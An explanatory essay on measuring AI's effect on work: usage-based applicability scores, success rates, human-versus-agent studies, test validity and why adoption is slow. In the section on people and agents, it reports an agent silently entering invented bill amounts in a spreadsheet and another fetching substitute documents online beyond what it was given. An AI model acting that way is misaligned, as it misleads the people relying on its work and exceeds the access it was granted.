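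The matching is only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.51, and GPT-4o agreed with people at 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to unclear boundaries between activities, which often leave no single right answer.

They then gave each occupation an "AI applicability score". Only activities that make up at least 0.05% of use count towards it:

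score = sum of (importance × completion rate × scope share)

Importance is the activity's weight in the job. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished what the user asked for. The scope share is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

Suppose a shop assistant's job is 50% answering enquiries, 30% keeping records and 20% stocking shelves. If the chatbot completes 80% of enquiries and has enough scope in half of them, enquiries add 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. If it completes 70% of record-keeping tasks and has enough scope in 40% of them, records add about 0.08. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about stocking shelves, so that adds nothing, and the total is 0.28. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score once for users' goals and once for the chatbot's actions, then average the two.

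| Occupational group | Score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Sales representatives, services | 0.35 |
| Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Construction trades workers | 0.07 |
| Legal support workers | 0.06 |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

The general pattern is believable. Interpreters, writers and customer service representatives rank near the top, and most occupations overlap somewhat with what people use the chatbot for, because most involve some work with information. Some details are odd. Concierges score higher than programmers, presumably because much of a concierge's job is answering questions, and legal support workers score lower than builders, although legal support involves a lot of reading and writing.

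The scores partly agree with expert ratings. Office and administrative support scores near the top and has the smallest gap on the OECD's index, but production and food preparation, which also have small gaps on that index, score low in use. Since the conversations date from 2024, the scores are best treated as a ranking of occupations by how useful an older, text-based chatbot was in them.

### Use, successful use and replacement

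To allow for failures, Anthropic also estimates "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could do successfully. The estimate weights each task by how long it takes, how often workers do it and how often Claude succeeds. Data entry workers had some of the highest effective coverage even though people had used Claude for only two of their nine listed tasks, because one of the two, reading and entering data, fills most of their time. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but their effective coverage was lower because those tasks don't include the laboratory research that takes up most of their day.

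These estimates depend on Claude's own judgement of which conversations succeeded. Microsoft's researchers also used a model to judge whether tasks were completed. When people checked a similar set of conversations, their agreement with each other was only 0.25 on the same scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two readers may disagree about whether a chatbot's draft completed the task, and neither knows what the user did with it.

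Claude also succeeded less often on longer tasks. When businesses sent it work through their own software, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer in ordinary chats, where users can break up a task and correct mistakes along the way. But people choose which tasks to give Claude, and if they avoid those they expect it to fail, the success rates overstate how well it would do on all the tasks in a job. A better model might not raise the rates, because users may respond by giving it harder work.

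These usage records do not measure whether AI can replace workers. Anthropic compared its usage data with an earlier estimate of what language models could do in theory. For computer and mathematical jobs, the technology news site TechInformed reports figures of 94% of tasks in theory and 33% in use. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that the annotators behind the theoretical estimate judged whether a language model could save at least half the time on a task, so a task could count even if a person still had to do the rest of it.

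According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that unemployment had not risen in the affected professions, though it saw early warning signs among young workers. Even fully automating a task does not necessarily reduce employment. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over one of a bank teller's main tasks. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

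### People and agents on the same tasks

Usage records show little about how AI does the work. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues recorded 48 sessions by human professionals and 64 by AI agents on the same 16 tasks. They had chosen the tasks to represent skills used in 287 occupations. They saved every mouse click, key press and command, then used a language model to group these into steps such as "clean the data" and "make the slides".

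People and agents shared 83% of steps and almost always did them in the same order, but they carried out those steps very differently. People used Excel, PowerPoint and design software, looking at the result as they went, while agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including logos and slides. This probably explains some of the faults in the agents' work. A person dragging a picture into place can see that it covers the title, but running a program to place the picture doesn't reveal the overlap.

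The agents' success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower than the humans'. In one task, an agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it entered invented but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched for other versions online. This might have been harmless because the reports were public, but it could have been disastrous with a client's private accounts. The humans also did useful things that nobody had requested. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while all the agents' pages worked only on laptops.

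The agents were much cheaper than people, and much faster even on tasks that both completed successfully. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands. Wang and colleagues note that someone may still have to check the agents' work. Checking for invented bills could mean reading every bill again, which would remove much of the saving.

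The human professionals could also use AI, and did so in about a quarter of their sessions. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people who didn't use it, while those who handed over the entire task were 17.7% slower because they spent so long reviewing and fixing the output. The second result is weak because the reported percentages imply only about three such sessions, and the people in them may have been less skilled to begin with.

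### A workplace study at Anthropic

By October 2026, companies had much better agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied their own employer, which has reorganised much of its work around AI. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. The researchers also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

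Following the same people rules out better hiring as an explanation, but other causes remain possible. Employees may adopt a new tool just when they have a lot to do, or the company may reorganise a team at the same time. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Anthropic sells the tools, so a similar independent study would be more convincing.

Wilmers and colleagues report that human attention had become the bottleneck to further gains. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees were building tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge. A test that scores only an agent's output does not measure the human attention needed to oversee the agent, which grows as the agent produces more.

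### What test scores predict in people

Employers give applicants cognitive tests because the scores predict job performance to some extent. For years, the standard estimate of the correlation between the two was 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31.

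Employers tend to hire applicants with higher scores, so scores vary less among the people they hire than among all applicants. This weakens the correlation researchers can observe among employees, so they adjust it upwards. In their revision, Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had made this adjustment far too large, especially in studies that tested existing employees, many of whom had been hired without the test.

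A correlation of 0.31 means that test scores account for about 10% of the differences in job performance, compared with 26% under the older estimate. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker about 60% of the time. Such a test is useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it predicts any one person's performance poorly. Tests that used samples of the work predicted performance about as well, with a correlation of 0.33.

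Even this modest relationship depends on abilities that, as Davis pointed out, human tests leave out because nearly everyone has them. A reasoning test for bookkeepers doesn't check whether they will remember on Tuesday what their manager told them on Monday, or ask for help instead of inventing an invoice number. These abilities hardly affect which applicants do better, so scores can correlate with job performance even though the test doesn't measure them.

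An AI system with a jagged profile may score as well as a person on the test but lack one or more of the abilities that usually accompany that score in people. From the correlation in people, we would predict that a bookkeeper who scored two standard deviations above average would perform about 0.6 standard deviations above average at work. This calculation would give the same prediction for an AI system with that score, even if the system forgot every instruction overnight. The correlation describes people, so the prediction may not hold for the AI system.

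Test scores could also underestimate how well a system performs at work. A system with a mediocre score on visual puzzles might be an excellent bookkeeper because it reads the accounts as text, never gets tired and can check every entry twice. Researchers would have to measure both test scores and work performance for many AI systems to find out how well one predicts the other.

### Testing the same link in AI systems

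Nobody seems to have published a close equivalent of the human studies, in which many AI systems would take the same tests and then do the same job for months. The closest studies either lack a cognitive test or measure performance on another benchmark instead of at work.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He randomly assigned each participant one of 13 AI models or no AI, and experienced professionals graded their work from 0 to 7. The tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating a contract with a supplier, took about 26 minutes on average. He compared the results with each model's release date and the computing power used to train it. Newer models and models trained with more computing power tend to score higher on benchmarks.

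People finished tasks about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models. The link between speed and computing power alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Merali also graded the models' unaided work on analytical and writing tasks. The average grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI.

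But when people worked with a model, the average grade was about 4.35 whichever model they used. People improved the weaker models' work and made the strongest models' work worse. The models' own grades were therefore a very poor predictor of the quality of assisted work.

Merali concludes that users limit how much of a model's ability reaches the finished product. The pay may have contributed, because participants earned a fixed amount per task plus a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, which gave anyone maximising hourly earnings a reason to finish quickly. The models also had limited tools, and the gains were much smaller on tasks that needed several programs. An earlier experiment by Merali had a different result. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) tested 13 models with 300 professional translators and found that a tenfold increase in computing power made the translators 12.3%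 faster and also improved their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Better models can therefore raise the quality of assisted work, at least in some jobs.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included many more models but no workers. It used Artificial Analysis's scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which were "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks, including GDPval. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other 11, using the 96 model versions that had scores on all 12. A model's average score on the other 11 explained 77% of the differences between models on the economic benchmark. Treating the scores as three separate abilities raised this to 81%.

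The 77% for AI models and the 10% for people measure different things. Zhu predicted scores on one test from scores on others, including the remaining economic benchmarks. The models also differed much more in ability than typical job applicants do, which makes prediction easier. Release date and similar basic facts explained 46% of the differences without any test scores. Employers usually have to choose between a few leading models released around the same time, so the overall trend of improvement is little help to them.

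Zhu acknowledges that the results do not show whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. ADeLe's predictions on new questions have the same limit, because those questions also come from benchmarks. There is good evidence that AI systems that do well on some tests tend to do well on others, but little evidence about whether their scores predict performance at work.

In a proper study, researchers would measure the cognitive profiles of perhaps 30 AI systems and randomly divide one company's cases among them. They would then compare the profiles with outcomes such as correct refunds or complaints that customers had to make twice. They would need to repeat this in several occupations, because an ability that is crucial in one may not matter in another. Companies would have replaced many of the systems before a long study ended, but researchers could still learn which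 abilities mattered most, and that might stay true for longer than any ranking of models.

### Why high scores may bring slow change

Many researchers have noticed that AI's benchmark scores rise faster than its effects on the economy. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI give three reasons for this gap that concern the benchmarks: designers often calibrate them against older models rather than people, include only tasks that are easy to grade, and can't always stop developers from training models to do well on them. If the scores do measure ability at least roughly, there are four main explanations for slow change at work. Each predicts a different result from an experiment a company could run with its existing AI system.

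| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing abilities | Provide all the files, a good method and several attempts | The system keeps failing at the same steps |
| Unreliability | Run the same case 20 times | It succeeds on some runs and fails on others |
| Lack of context | Provide what an experienced colleague knows | The success rate rises sharply |
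| Slow organisational change | Let randomly chosen offices redesign their work around the system | Output rises in those offices |

Wang and colleagues tried something like this on a very small scale. When they showed an agent how a person had worked through the scanned bills, one at a time, it copied the method and got the figures right. Its earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to a poor choice of method rather than an inability to read bills. In another task, an agent couldn't find its way through folders to the right data, and a human example didn't help. When a person fetched the files, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. The agent could do the rest of the task, but its inability to find the files had hidden this. These are single cases with 2025 agents, but they show that failures on different tasks can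 have very different causes.

Unreliability and missing abilities can produce the same average score, so benchmarks that report only an average can't distinguish between them. One system might always handle refunds correctly and always get contract disputes wrong, while another has a 50% chance of success with either. If half the calls are about refunds, both score 50%. A company could give all its refunds to the first system, but it would have to check every answer from the second. When Anthropic allowed for failures, its forecast of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2.

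The evidence about context comes mostly from workers' opinions. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and compared their answers with how they used it. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Respondents most often named judgement and awareness of the situation as things AI would never be able to do. Experienced workers may know better what their jobs involve, or they may overestimate how much of the work only they can do. An experiment could help settle this by giving an AI system several months of a team's emails, notes and past decisions and measuring how much the system's work improved.

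There is better evidence that organisations and users are slow to adapt. Merali's participants worked faster and got better grades with AI, but their grades were no higher with the strongest models than with weaker ones, even though the strongest could produce excellent work alone. Anthropic employees had to redesign how they monitored agents because they couldn't read everything. In the March report, the success rate of conversations was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had used Claude for at least six months, or 3 points higher when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. That difference is fairly small, and some of it may be due to people with poor results having stopped using Claude. Individual users' practice probably explains only a little of the delay, though redesigning a whole department could have a much larger effect.

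More than one explanation can be right, even within a single job. A hospital's AI system may be unable to examine patients, make occasional mistakes in letters, lack information about an informal agreement with another ward, and need legal approval that takes a year. Fixing one of these problems might change little until the others were fixed too, so experiments that change one thing at a time could make all four look unimportant. Researchers would also need to test fixes in combination.

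*Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) proposes benchmarks that follow realistic sequences of work, including coordinating with other people and checking results. It also proposes benchmarks in which several agents act as staff and managers. Both kinds would catch problems that arise between tasks. They can't show how quickly a real company would change its procedures, which researchers can learn only from companies. Many firms already introduce new software one office at a time, and if they chose the order at random, they could measure its effect at little extra cost.
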